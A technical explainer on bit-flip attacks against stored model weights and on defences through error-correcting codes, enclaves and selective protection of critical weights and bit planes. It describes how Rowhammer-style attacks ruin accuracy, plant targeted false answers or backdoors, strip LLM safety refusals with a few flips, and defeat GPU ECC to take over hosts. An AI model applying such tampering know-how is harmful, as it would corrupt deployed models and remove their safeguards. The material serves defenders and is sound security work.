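# Protecting critical model weights against bit-flip tampering with error-correcting codes and trusted execution environments

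## How a flipped bit changes a model, and the two protections

A neural network consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights, and the computer then keeps them in memory and reads them again for every answer. There are often tens of millions of weights in an image classifier and billions in a large language model (LLM). Memory holds each weight as a short string of bits. A *bit flip* is a change in one of these bits, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, without a legitimate write. It changes the model even though the program code and inputs stay the same.

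Bits in a model's weights can flip by accident, through hardware faults, or in a *bit-flip attack*, where someone deliberately flips chosen bits to change the model's behaviour. Two families of technique protect the stored weights. *Error-correcting codes* (ECC) add extra bits to the data, which the machine uses to detect and repair some errors. *Trusted execution environments* (TEEs), also called enclaves, keep the weights, or the means of checking them, in a part of the machine that the attacker cannot write to. Each technique requires extra memory, computing time or both, and the amount usually grows with *coverage*, the share of a model's weights under protection. Engineers therefore often propose protecting only the *critical weights*, those that a chosen ranking predicts would do the most damage if corrupted.

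### What one flip does to a number

The effect of a flip depends on the number format and the position of the bit. Many deployed models use *quantised weights*, small integers that represent the original fractions, here usually 8 bits long (INT8). A scale factor converts the integer back into a fraction, so with a scale of 0.01, the integer 5 represents 0.05. Two's complement, the usual encoding for signed integers, gives the eight bits the values −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from left to right, so 00000101 is 4 + 1 = 5. Flipping the leftmost bit, the sign bit, produces 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. This changes the weight from 0.05 to −1.23, which has the opposite sign and is about 25 times the size. Flipping the rightmost bit instead would change 5 to 4, which hardly any test of the model would reveal.

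INT8 at least limits the damage, because no flip can push a weight outside the range from −128 to 127. Floating-point formats have no such limit. A 16-bit floating-point number (FP16) has one sign bit, five exponent bits that form a number *e*, and ten mantissa bits that form a number *m*. For *e* between 1 and 30, the number's size is 2^(*e*−15) × (1 + *m*/1024). The number 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, so *e* = 14 and the size is 2^(−1). *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) works through a flip of the top exponent bit. The bits 01110 become 11110, *e* rises to 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768, which is 65,536 times its original value.

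The damage is worse for weights between 1 and 2. Their exponent bits are 01111, and the flip changes them to 11111, a pattern the format reserves for special values. A weight of exactly 1.0 becomes infinity, and any other weight in that range becomes "not-a-number", the marker for an undefined result. Any sum that includes a not-a-number is also not-a-number, so the fault spreads through the rest of the calculation.

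| Format | Weight before | Bit that flips | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | +5 | lowest | +4 |
| INT8 | +5 | second highest | +69 |
| INT8 | +5 | sign | −123 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.500488 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | sign | −0.5 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| FP16 | 1.0 | top exponent bit | infinity |
| FP16 | 1.5 | top exponent bit | not-a-number |

BF16, another 16-bit format common in LLMs, has a wider range because it uses eight bits for the exponent. The same flip changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10^38. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, therefore describe INT8 models as sturdier, typically requiring more flips from an attacker.

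Every FP16 weight with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit. Nearly all weights in a trained network are this small, so the catastrophic flip for them is a change of that bit from 0 to 1. The bits at the same position across all weights are called a *bit plane*. A defender can therefore reduce overhead by protecting only some weights, or only some bit planes across all weights, but the two choices may not protect against the same attacks.

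### How flips come about, and what an attacker must have

Ordinary hardware produces bit errors even without tampering. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Coping with Bit Errors using Error Correction Codes* (2012) treats them as inevitable in storage media. It describes storage as communication across time, since data may change between being written and being read. These errors occur at random, and most affect bits that matter little.

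*Rowhammer* gives an attacker some control over where a flip lands. Main memory (DRAM) stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and the machine refreshes the charge at regular intervals. Rapid, repeated access to one row makes charge leak from cells in neighbouring rows, and if enough leaks before the next refresh, a bit there flips. The attacker can therefore change the victim's data without accessing it. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found that flipping a bit on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU), took at least 12,300 activations of a row within a refresh period of about 22 milliseconds. They cite a fall in the threshold for processor memory from 139,000 activations in the older DDR3 generation to 10,000 in DDR4, as cells shrank and moved closer together. Newer memory is harder to attack but still vulnerable. According to Guo and colleagues,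 the first successful attack on DDR5 worked on only one of ten modules, but a later attack, Phoenix, produced flips reliably.

A working attack on a model requires much more than the ability to flip a bit. Most published attacks assume that the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can use a small sample of data to compute which changes would do the most damage. The attacker does not need the training data. This assumption is easily met if the developer has published the weights, but it is a strong assumption for a secret model.

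The attacker must also run code on the same machine. Lin and colleagues assume a GPU that several customers take turns using, an attacker with ordinary user rights, and a victim whose data is in the same bank of memory chips as the attacker's. They also assume the GPU's error correction is turned off.

The hardware also limits which bits an attacker can flip. A vulnerable memory cell sits at a fixed place and usually flips in only one direction. *DeepHammer* (2020), an attack on models in processor memory, therefore starts by profiling the machine's weak cells. It targets a weight bit only if some weak cell matches both the bit's offset within a memory page and the direction of the flip. The attacker thus flips the most damaging bits within reach, which may rank well below the most damaging bits in the model. The reachable bits differ from machine to machine, so a defender who computes one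 damage ranking for all deployments cannot know which bits in it will be attacked.

All this evidence comes from laboratories. *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* (Sims, 2026) notes that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack in the wild.

### Three aims

The simplest aim is to wreck accuracy, so that a classifier guesses or a language model produces nonsense. This needs the least precision, but users are likely to notice. Some attackers try to delay detection. Guo and colleagues cite SilentStriker, which makes an LLM's answers wrong but leaves its prose fluent.

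An attacker may instead want the model to give a chosen output on chosen inputs and otherwise behave normally. TFL does this to LLMs. In its example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly. The search favours bits that make the false answer more likely, penalises those that hurt performance on other material, and uses fewer than 50 flips. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) lists a related attack, OneFlip, which plants a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) in an unquantised network with one flip. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends targeted attacks to LLM programs that work through a task in several stages. A defender who monitors overall accuracy will miss attacks of this kind. A ranking of critical weights based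 on overall accuracy may miss them too, because the bits that redirect one answer are chosen to do little harm elsewhere.

The remaining aim is to remove trained refusals. Guo and colleagues report that PrisonBreak needs fewer than 25 flips to make safety-trained LLMs produce harmful content.

### How few flips it takes

Early research showed that a few chosen bit flips can do far more damage than many random ones. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced *progressive bit search*, from which most later methods derive. The procedure first computes the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in each stored bit would raise or lower the model's error. It ranks the bits by this estimate, tries the top-ranked flips in each layer of the network, measures the error each one causes, keeps the most damaging and undoes the rest. It then recomputes the gradient on the damaged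 network and repeats these steps. On ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 93 million weight bits in 8-bit form, 13 flips chosen this way cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point.

That contrast led to the hope that a defender could protect only a few weights, but it doesn't show that this would be enough. Progressive bit search is a greedy method that finds one damaging sequence of flips, in which each flip depends on those before it. The 13 bits are enough to ruin the network, but the procedure gives no reason to think they are the only set that would.

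GPUHammer later tested bit flips in real graphics memory instead of simulation. Lin and colleagues found eight bits they could flip on one A6000, and used four of them against five image classifiers with FP16 weights. They made up to 50 attempts on each classifier, shifting the model in memory by a random distance each time so that the same weak cell fell on a different weight. They reported the worst outcome. Two of the four cells lined up with the top exponent bit. Flipping one of these cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the average over the five models from 71.26% to 0.08%, no better than guessing among the test's thousand categories. The other two cells lined up with mantissa bits, and flipping those lowered the average only from 71.26% to 71.24%.

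For a defender, the number of attempts matters more than the headline figure. The attackers flipped a bit in whichever weight the random shift put on the weak cell, without ranking the weights. Even so, eight attempts with the first of the exponent cells were enough, on average across the models, to destroy more than 99% of the original accuracy. This fits an earlier simulation, Terminal Brain Damage, which Lin and colleagues cite for the estimate that almost half of a network's weights are vulnerable to a flip of the top exponent bit. If that estimate is right, protecting only the most critical 1% of weights does little for an unquantised classifier, and the same effort would be better used to protect the top exponent bit of every weight.

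Lin and colleagues saw no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. With weights in 32-bit format, none of the weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit, and the damage stayed small. Every flip they saw was a single-bit error, which error correction can repair. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that GPUThor, a 2026 attack from the same group, has since got past that correction on some cards.

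The evidence for LLMs covers more models but is weaker on hardware, because SBFA simulates the flips instead of producing them in physical memory. Guo and colleagues make the attack harder to spot by requiring each altered weight to stay between the smallest and largest values already in its layer. This rules out a flip from 0.5 to 32,768, so a check for abnormally large weights would find nothing. They score each weight by multiplying its gradient by the largest change that a permitted flip can cause, then test the top hundred candidates on the model itself.

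They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on classifying text as positive or negative (SST-2). An attack counted as a success if accuracy fell below chance, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2. With BF16 weights, a single flip succeeded every time. When the attack could alter only the INT8 weights of quantised models, a single flip succeeded in 11 of 14 cases. Most successful attacks reduced accuracy to zero or close to it. Because even guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, a score of zero there means that the output no longer contained usable answers. These are the attacker's best results from three runs, each scored on 100 examples. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a single flip reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 0%, though its sensational framing is a reason for caution.

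Quantised models can still contain floating-point numbers that a defender could easily overlook. The software that Guo and colleagues used to convert models to INT8 leaves some small sets of numbers, such as those that normalise the signal between layers, in floating-point form because they take up little memory. When the attack could also target these numbers, a single bit flip succeeded in all 14 cases. A scheme that protects only the INT8 weights therefore leaves out some of the most vulnerable numbers in the model, even though protecting them would add relatively little overhead.

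### How error-correcting codes repair a flip

Every error-correcting code relies on redundant bits. The simplest form is a single parity bit, set so that the total number of 1s in a block is even. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd, which shows that there is an error but not which bit to repair. Two flips leave the count even, so they go undetected.

More *check bits*, the extra bits that a code adds, can locate the error. Data bits and check bits together form a *codeword*. Only some strings of bits are valid codewords, and the strength of a code depends on how far apart they are. The distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, and a code's minimum distance *d* is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. The lecture slides of MIT OpenCourseWare (2012) give two rules based on this minimum distance. To detect up to *t* errors, a code needs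 *d* ≥ *t* + 1, so that *t* flips cannot turn one valid codeword into another. To correct up to *t* errors, it needs *d* ≥ 2*t* + 1, so that the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other codeword.

The smallest useful Hamming code, named after its inventor, has four data bits, three check bits and a minimum distance of 3. Take the last four bits of the weight +5 from above, 0101. Number the positions from 1 to 7, put check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data bits at 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even in its own group of positions:

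- the check bit at 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- the check bit at 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- the check bit at 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored codeword | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After a flip at position 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

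The decoder reads the damaged string and counts the 1s in each group. It finds two in the group of check bit 1, which is even, and three in each of the groups of check bits 2 and 4, which is odd. The decoder adds the numbers of the check bits with odd groups, 2 + 4, to get 6, the position of the error. It then flips that bit back and returns 0101. The groups are laid out so that this sum always gives the right position if only one bit is wrong.

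Two flips make this decoder change the wrong bit. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only the group of check bit 1 comes out odd, so the sum points to position 1 and the decoder flips a bit that was correct. It then returns 0110, which is 6 instead of 5. This is a *miscorrection*, a repair that produces wrong data because the codeword held more errors than the code can correct.

One more check bit removes the ambiguity. It makes the number of 1s in the entire codeword even and raises the minimum distance to 4. The result is called *SEC-DED*, for single error correction, double error detection. A single flip makes the total number of 1s odd, and the group checks show where it is. Two flips leave the total even, but the group checks still fail, so the decoder reports an error without attempting a repair. This agrees with the general rule from the same slides that correcting one error and detecting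 two at once requires *d* ≥ 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The accompanying classroom explanation from MIT OpenCourseWare says that one would recognise a string with two errors as an error but would not try to correct it, because it lies halfway between codewords.

Three flips can again lead the decoder to a wrong correction. They make the overall count of 1s odd, just as one flip does, so the decoder treats them as a single error. Suppose positions 5, 6 and 7 of the example all flip. Only the group of check bit 4 comes out odd, so the decoder changes position 4 and returns 0010. The weight fragment that was 5 is now 2, and the machine logs a successful repair. This happens because a string three steps away from the true codeword can be one step away from a different codeword.

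Actual memory uses longer codewords because they need proportionally fewer check bits. A SEC-DED code for 64 data bits needs eight, an overhead of 12.5%, whereas the four-bit example with its extra bit doubles the storage. However, the code can still correct only one flip per codeword, and each codeword now covers more data. Sixty-four bits hold eight INT8 weights, and two flips anywhere among those eight are more than the code can repair. This tradeoff works well for scattered accidents, since two independent faults rarely hit the same codeword, but the protection is much weaker against an attacker who can steer flips into one codeword.

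### What an enclave adds, and the question of coverage

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or write. The processor enforces the boundary, so a program outside the enclave cannot overwrite a weight inside it by ordinary means, even with administrator rights. A defender can keep the weights in the enclave and run the part of the model that uses them there, or leave the weights in ordinary memory and keep only a trusted record in the enclave to check them against. Rowhammer, however, changes memory cells physically, without issuing a write that the processor could refuse. Protection against it therefore depends largely on whether the enclave also has *memory integrity protection*, hardware that detects when stored data differs from what the enclave last wrote. Isolation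 can help even without this hardware. Lin and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode gives an entire GPU to one customer, which rules out the shared memory banks that their attack requires.

With either protection, a designer has to decide how much of the model to cover. Results such as that of Rakin and colleagues, in which flipping 13 chosen bits did damage that flipping a hundred random bits could not, suggest that most of the model hardly needs protection. But covering only a small part works only if *locking* those weights, so that the attacker cannot change them, leaves no other attack that is nearly as easy. Guo and colleagues made a first test of that condition. In Llama 3.1 8B, an LLM with eight billion weights, they found many of the critical bits in a single matrix of the second layer, which holds about 0.7% of all the weights. When they barred the attack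 from that matrix and searched again, they still found 18 other bits, most of them in the corresponding matrix of the layer before. Flipping any one of these bits reduced accuracy to near zero.

That result comes from one model, and the defence excluded one component rather than locking the top-ranked weights across the whole network. Choosing the weights better, protecting a somewhat larger share of them or protecting different bit planes might have limited the attacker much more. Can protecting a small, well-chosen part of the weights be enough, and against which of the attacker's aims?

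## Turning on the memory's own error correction, and what still gets through

*System-level ECC*, as NVIDIA calls it, is the first protection to turn on when serving a model on a graphics card, and the card may already have it. The card stores check bits for everything in its memory and checks them on every read. This SEC-DED protection repairs one flipped bit per codeword and reports two without repairing them. It covers every weight, so nobody has to rank them by importance, and it includes the small sets of floating-point numbers that a scheme for INT8 weights can miss.

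In 2025, turning on the memory's error correction was enough to stop every published Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA's graphics memory. By August 2026, it no longer stopped all of them, though it still repairs the great majority of flips.

### What the setting covers and costs

NVIDIA first recommended ECC against Rowhammer on 9 July 2025, in response to GPUHammer. Its notice says the test used an A6000 on which system-level ECC "was not enabled", according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a mailing-list post that quotes The Register. CISO2CISO quotes NVIDIA as recommending that customers who need more assurance use professional and data-centre cards instead of consumer ones, and make sure that ECC is on. The advice applies to workstation and data-centre cards from the Volta generation to Blackwell, as well as the Jetson line, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever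 GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

Whether ECC is on by default depends on the card. In *Impact of enabling ECC on power and performance*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an operator of more than 500 RTX 8000 cards reports that ECC was off on all of them. The operator checked only because one card was returning wrong results, and turning ECC on immediately revealed a series of double-bit errors. In *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell datacentrum ECC OFF*, a user says that error correction on this newer card is built into the memory and always active, although NVIDIA's status tool can show it as off when the card is in graphics mode. These are users' reports, so an operator should confirm the status of each card model.

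Customers who rent a GPU may be unable to turn on ECC. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested three GPU models through a cloud provider that leaves ECC off and doesn't let customers enable it.

ECC adds moderate overhead. The Hacker News (2025), in its coverage of GPUHammer, reports that ECC slows machine-learning inference on an A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. That is 3 GB of the card's 48 GB, which matters mainly if the model barely fits.

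The baseline for any scheme that protects only critical weights is hardware ECC, which covers the whole model using about a sixteenth of the memory. A software scheme that uses about as much memory to cover 1% of the weights would make little sense as a replacement, but it might be useful as a second layer if it stops errors that the hardware misses.

### Earlier failures in server memory

Rowhammer attacks had already defeated ECC in ordinary servers. *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (2019), by Cojocar, Razavi, Giuffrida and Bos, was the first to demonstrate this, using DDR3 server memory. Lin and colleagues also cite *ECC.fail* (2025), which showed the same on DDR4 servers, and Phoenix, which succeeded on DDR5 chips with built-in error correction.

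In the DDR3 and DDR4 work, reading a word took measurably longer when the memory had to correct it. An attacker could therefore locate single flips while ECC was still repairing them, and use them to find codewords with several weak cells. Lin and colleagues saw no such delay in memory reads on NVIDIA's cards, but any user of a card can read its counter of corrected errors, and programs take noticeably longer to finish when the counter changes.

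The weakness of SEC-DED was well known before anyone broke it on a GPU. Earlier GPU attacks produced too few bit flips to exploit it.

### How often flips share a codeword

Lin and colleagues tested four Ampere-generation workstation cards with GDDR6 memory: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they spent a day attacking each of four memory banks per card and found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. GPUHammer had found 16 per gigabyte on the A6000.

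This increase matters because the number of codewords with two or more flips grows roughly with the square of the number of flips. Suppose *n* flips fall at random over *N* codewords. The flips form about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair lands in the same codeword with probability 1/*N*, so the expected number of pairs sharing a codeword is about *n*²/(2*N*). A gigabyte contains about 134 million 64-bit words. At 72,000 flips per gigabyte, about 19 of these words would have two or more flips. At 377,000 flips, about 530 would, so a fivefold increase in flips produces about 27 times as many such words. At GPUHammer's rate, the expected number is about one in a million, so NVIDIA's 2025 advice was sound for that attack.

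The real codewords on these cards are probably longer than 64 bits. NVIDIA does not disclose its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues infer from observed errors that one byte of check bits covers 16 bytes of data. This ratio matches the 6.25% loss of memory. The cards also sometimes repaired two flips within the same 32 bytes, which suggests two separate codewords. With half as many codewords in each gigabyte, the estimates double to about 1,060 and 39.

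The inferred layout has eight check bits for every 128 data bits, but a full SEC-DED code would need nine. One of the eight would have to track whether the total number of 1s is even. The other seven can distinguish only 128 positions, and the code must cover 136. Either NVIDIA's code is arranged differently, or some double flips look like single ones and lead to a wrong repair. The only silent error in the ECC tests involved three flips, so there is no direct evidence that double flips cause wrong repairs. Still, an operator should not assume that the card will catch every double flip.

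The random estimate can be compared with the number of double flips that Lin and colleagues found in 16-byte blocks with ECC off. The four banks they tested hold half a gigabyte on the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte on each of the other cards.

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips expected at random, four banks | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 10 | 13 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 10 | 15 |
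| A5000 | 377,552 | 266 | 306 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 49 | 53 |

The total is 387 double flips, compared with about 335 expected. Some of the excess probably arises because some banks on a card are more vulnerable than others. The A5000 also had two blocks with triple flips. Random placement would produce an average of about 0.5 such blocks, but two cases are too few to show clustering.

Weak cells are scattered almost at random, but each stays in the same place, so an attacker can search for the rare codewords that contain two or three of them and try to get valuable data stored there. The calculation estimates how many of these codewords a card has. It does not give the probability that an attacker will succeed in tampering with a particular model, which depends on how well the attacker can control where the model sits in memory.

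The counts may also overstate how many bits an attacker could flip at any one moment. Lin and colleagues filled the memory with four artificial test patterns, and more than half of the flips occurred with one of them. Most weak cells flip in only one direction, so with real weights in memory, some of these cells would probably already hold the value they can't flip from.

### What happens with ECC on

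Lin and colleagues could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they had in their own laboratory. With ECC on, attacks on four banks caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it silently miscorrected. Press reports have blurred the difference between these results and those with ECC off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) presents the 387 double and two triple errors as results with ECC on, and describes a takeover of the host computer on all four cards despite ECC.

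The card silently repaired all the other flips, returning the correct data and adding one to its counter. A served model's answers stay the same after such a repair, so users notice nothing. All of GPUHammer's flips would have been repaired this way. The test program used to detect repairs took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when a correction occurred, so a service under heavy attack might slow down.

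A double flip usually causes a crash. On the tested cards, one uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU, which stays unusable until someone resets it. The 94 errors occurred about once an hour. The Next Web and CyberInsider (2026) both report one reset every two hours, which does not match the paper's figures. Lin and colleagues estimate one crash every 20 minutes for the more vulnerable A5000.

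A crash takes a served model offline instead of making it give wrong answers. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, the average an earlier study measured for cloud machines, one crash an hour makes the A6000 unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. After each uncorrectable error, the card also replaces the affected row of memory with one of the eight spares in its bank. After the ninth such error in one bank, the card reports that it can no longer replace rows, which makes it eligible for return as defective. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours.

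For about 10 milliseconds between the card detecting the error and the crash, programs already running on the card can still read the corrupted data. That data often contains more errors than the attacker caused, because the decoder attempts a repair anyway. Between two and thirteen bits were wrong, about five on average. A model could use a corrupted weight during this time, but the host can no longer send the GPU new commands, so the result is unlikely to reach a user.

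With three flips in a codeword, the card can return wrong data without raising an alarm. In the one case on the A6000, the card classified the error as correctable and flipped a fourth bit. A model whose weights were corrupted this way would run with the altered values until someone reloaded it, and the only trace would be one more corrected error in the card's counter.

The damage depends on which bits change. Sixteen bytes hold eight FP16 weights, so eight of the 128 data bits are top exponent bits, and flipping one of these can be enough to ruin a classifier. If four wrong bits fell at random among the 128, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one was a top exponent bit. Lin and colleagues did not test this on a model. With ECC on, they attacked page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory a program may use.

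A page table is a more dangerous target than any single weight. An attacker who alters one can gain access to other programs' memory, and from there take control of the host computer. They can then overwrite the weights with ordinary writes instead of flipping bits, and the card will compute valid check bits for the new values. ECC detects data that changed without a write, so it offers no protection against unauthorized writes.

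On the A6000, 26 of the 94 detected errors could be used this way, as could the one silent error. An attacker would need about four days to find such errors and less than two minutes to use one. The 26 detected errors gave control of the host only if its *IOMMU*, the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, was off. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on.

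The evidence that attacks can succeed with ECC on comes from one card, and the attacker was that card's only customer. It shows that untrusted code running on a card can take over the machine despite ECC. An attack on another customer's model on a shared, ECC-protected card is plausible, but nobody has shown one.

### Other cards and newer memory

The same attack produced no flips on any other card that Lin and colleagues tried, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and several Ada-generation workstation cards. It also produced none on the A30, which uses HBM2, a type of stacked memory common in data centres. NVIDIA also saw no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e with the same access patterns, according to The Next Web.

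The absence of flips on these cards is limited evidence that they are safe, because Lin and colleagues tested only one gigabyte on each, with patterns they had developed for different chips. They suggest that the cards may have other built-in defences that a more refined attack could overcome, or may not be vulnerable. The Next Web reports that the researchers also found no flips on GDDR7, but the researchers' list of tested cards includes none with that memory.

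According to Lin and colleagues, the A100, a widely used data-centre card, and later server cards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program it affects, so one error no longer stops everything on the card. These cards still use SEC-DED, so a triple flip could pass as a successful repair. That would require someone to produce triple flips on an A100, and so far no one has reported even a single flip there. The Next Web passes on a report that the takeover can still work on the A100, which is a broader claim than Lin and colleagues make.

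Recent memory types, including HBM3 and GDDR7, can also correct errors inside the memory chip, before the data leaves it. This *on-die ECC* makes an attack harder, but Lin and colleagues point out that it remains vulnerable to several flips at once, as Phoenix showed on DDR5. The Hacker News therefore overstated the protection in 2025 when it reported that cards such as the H100 and RTX 5090 were unaffected because of on-die ECC. Lin and colleagues also note that on-die ECC makes errors less visible, which hides some of the early signs of an attack from an operator who watches for corrected errors.

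### Running a service with ECC on

NVIDIA updated its advice on 21 August 2026, nearly four months after the researchers reported GPUThor to it. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing resources for research, NVIDIA still advises operators to keep ECC on wherever a card supports it, but no longer considers it complete protection by itself. It also advises them to turn on the IOMMU and verify that it works, prefer data-centre cards where they need more assurance, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update cannot fully solve the problem. OSG tells its members to deal first with shared systems, cards with GDDR6 memory and machines on which users can run arbitrary GPU programs.

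Every attack described here requires running code on the card, so who can do that probably matters most for a model server. Outsiders can do it directly if a company rents out time on shared cards or runs customers' code next to the model, but not if it serves one model on its own cards and accepts only text or images from users. The Next Web reports that the researchers will release their attack code on 15 November 2026, which leaves companies that let outsiders run code little time to change their settings.

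Monitoring can give an early warning, because an attacker usually causes many single flips before finding a useful double or triple one. A sudden rise in corrected errors, an unexpected reset or a newly retired row should all prompt an investigation. However, Lin and colleagues found that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. On the A5000, the attack produced up to 3,584 flips an hour, so the counter could reach that point within an hour or two. An operator should therefore read it every few minutes and set the alarm on the rate of increase, since a daily total could miss most of an attack.

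Stronger codes would catch more of the errors that still get through. Lin and colleagues mention Chipkill, a server technique that can correct the failure of an entire memory chip, but warn that it could take up considerably more storage and bandwidth on a GPU. They also recommend hardware that counts how often programs access each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Operators cannot add either to the cards they already own. Retiring damaged rows does not help against silent miscorrections, because only detected, uncorrectable errors trigger retirement. Operators can find a miscorrected weight only by checking the weights directly.

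## Deciding which weights to protect

To cover only part of a model with a second layer of protection behind the memory's own error correction, a defender needs a score that predicts how much damage a bit flip would do. Several scores in use come from attacks, because an attacker's search for the most damaging flips is much the same as a defender's search for what to protect. The defender has an advantage because they have the exact weights and suitable test data.

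### Scores for weights and layers

Many scores start from the *gradient*. Let *L* be the model's loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are on a sample of data, and let *g* be the rate at which *L* changes as one weight *w* increases. If a flip changes the weight by Δ*w*, the loss changes by about *g* × Δ*w*. In INT8, flipping bit *j* (0 for the lowest bit, 7 for the sign bit) moves the stored integer up or down by 2^*j*, and so moves the weight by *s* × 2^*j*, where *s* is the scale factor. Among weights with the same scale, flipping a given bit should therefore do the most damage where the *gradient magnitude*, |*g*|, is largest, provided the flip moves the weight in the harmful direction. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a sign flip is a large one, so progressive bit search tests its top candidates before choosing one.

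Computing gradients requires a sample of data and much more memory than running the model. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama 3 8B needs about 68 GB: 16 GB for the weights, 32 GB for the gradients and 20 GB for the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. This can prevent an attacker with modest hardware from computing gradients, but a company that serves such a model can usually compute them once.

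*Gradient times weight*, |*g* × *w*|, estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, since Δ*w* would then be −*w*. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), which hides an error-correcting code inside the weights, ranks the layers of LLMs by summing this product over each layer, computed from four multiple-choice prompts. The product suits flips of the top exponent bit in FP16, which change a small weight in proportion to its size. It suits INT8 less well, because flipping the sign bit there moves every weight by 128 steps, whatever its size, so multiplying by *w* favours large weights without justification.

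Almalky and colleagues score weights without using gradients. For a weight *W*ᵢⱼ that connects input channel *j* of a layer to output *i*, the score is |*W*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*A*ⱼ‖. Here ‖*A*ⱼ‖ is the *activation norm*, the square root of the summed squares of all values that arrive on channel *j* while the model processes sample text. They apply the score only within the layer ℓ that has the largest |σ(*h*ℓ) − σ(*h*ℓ₋₁)|, the change in the standard deviation σ of the activations between the layer's input *h*ℓ₋₁ and its output *h*ℓ. This requires only forward passes on any public dataset. They put the memory needed for Llama 3 8B at about 34 GB, half the figure for gradients, although they report an eight- to tenfold saving in another table of the same paper.

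The most direct method is to inject faults and measure the result. For vision models, Rahaman and colleagues flip 2% of the bits in one layer, leave the others intact, and record how far accuracy falls:

*S*ℓ = clean accuracy − average accuracy with random flips in layer ℓ

They then protect layers in order of *S*ℓ, covering as many as their resources allow. The method works with any number format and measures real damage instead of estimating it. It requires test data with known answers and at least one test run per layer, which took a few minutes for the largest vision model they tried. However, it cannot distinguish between weights within a layer. In a layer of a million INT8 weights, a 2% rate means about 160,000 flips. The test therefore measures how well the layer tolerates dense random faults, and a layer that tolerates them well could still contain a few vulnerable weights that an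 attacker would find.

| Score | What it computes | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | size of *w* | none | reading the weights once |
| Gradient magnitude | size of *g* | sample with a loss | backward pass, high memory use |
| Gradient times weight | size of *g* × *w* | sample with a loss | backward pass, high memory use |
| Weight magnitude times activation norm | size of *W*ᵢⱼ × norm of *A*ⱼ | any public text | forward pass |
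| Fault injection by layer | loss of accuracy | labelled test data | one or more test runs per layer |

### Choosing bit planes

A defender can also protect only the upper bits of the chosen weights. If random flips are equally likely in all eight bits of an INT8 weight, the sign bit accounts for 75% of the expected squared change in the weight, and the top four bits, including the sign bit, account for 99.6%. With those four bits protected, a single flip can change a weight by at most 8 quantization steps, a sixteenth of the change from flipping the sign bit.

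Known attacks also tend to flip bits in the top planes. When Rahaman and colleagues ran progressive bit search for 500 flips on a ResNet-18 trained on the small images in CIFAR-10, the flips clustered in the two highest planes and almost none were in the fourth. That attack could use any plane, so the result doesn't show what an attacker would do if limited to the lower planes.

The number of planes worth protecting depends on the network. With 12% of bits flipped at random, protecting four planes instead of three raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the ImageNet dataset from 76.5% to 80.9%, but made almost no difference to ResNet-18's. ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier, needed five protected planes.

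Protecting the top four planes of a quarter of the weights covers one-eighth of all the bits, as does protecting the sign plane of every weight. The first option lets an attacker flip the sign of any weight in the other three-quarters, while the second lets them move any weight by up to 64 steps, half as far as a sign flip. The better choice depends on how reliably the score identifies the right quarter.

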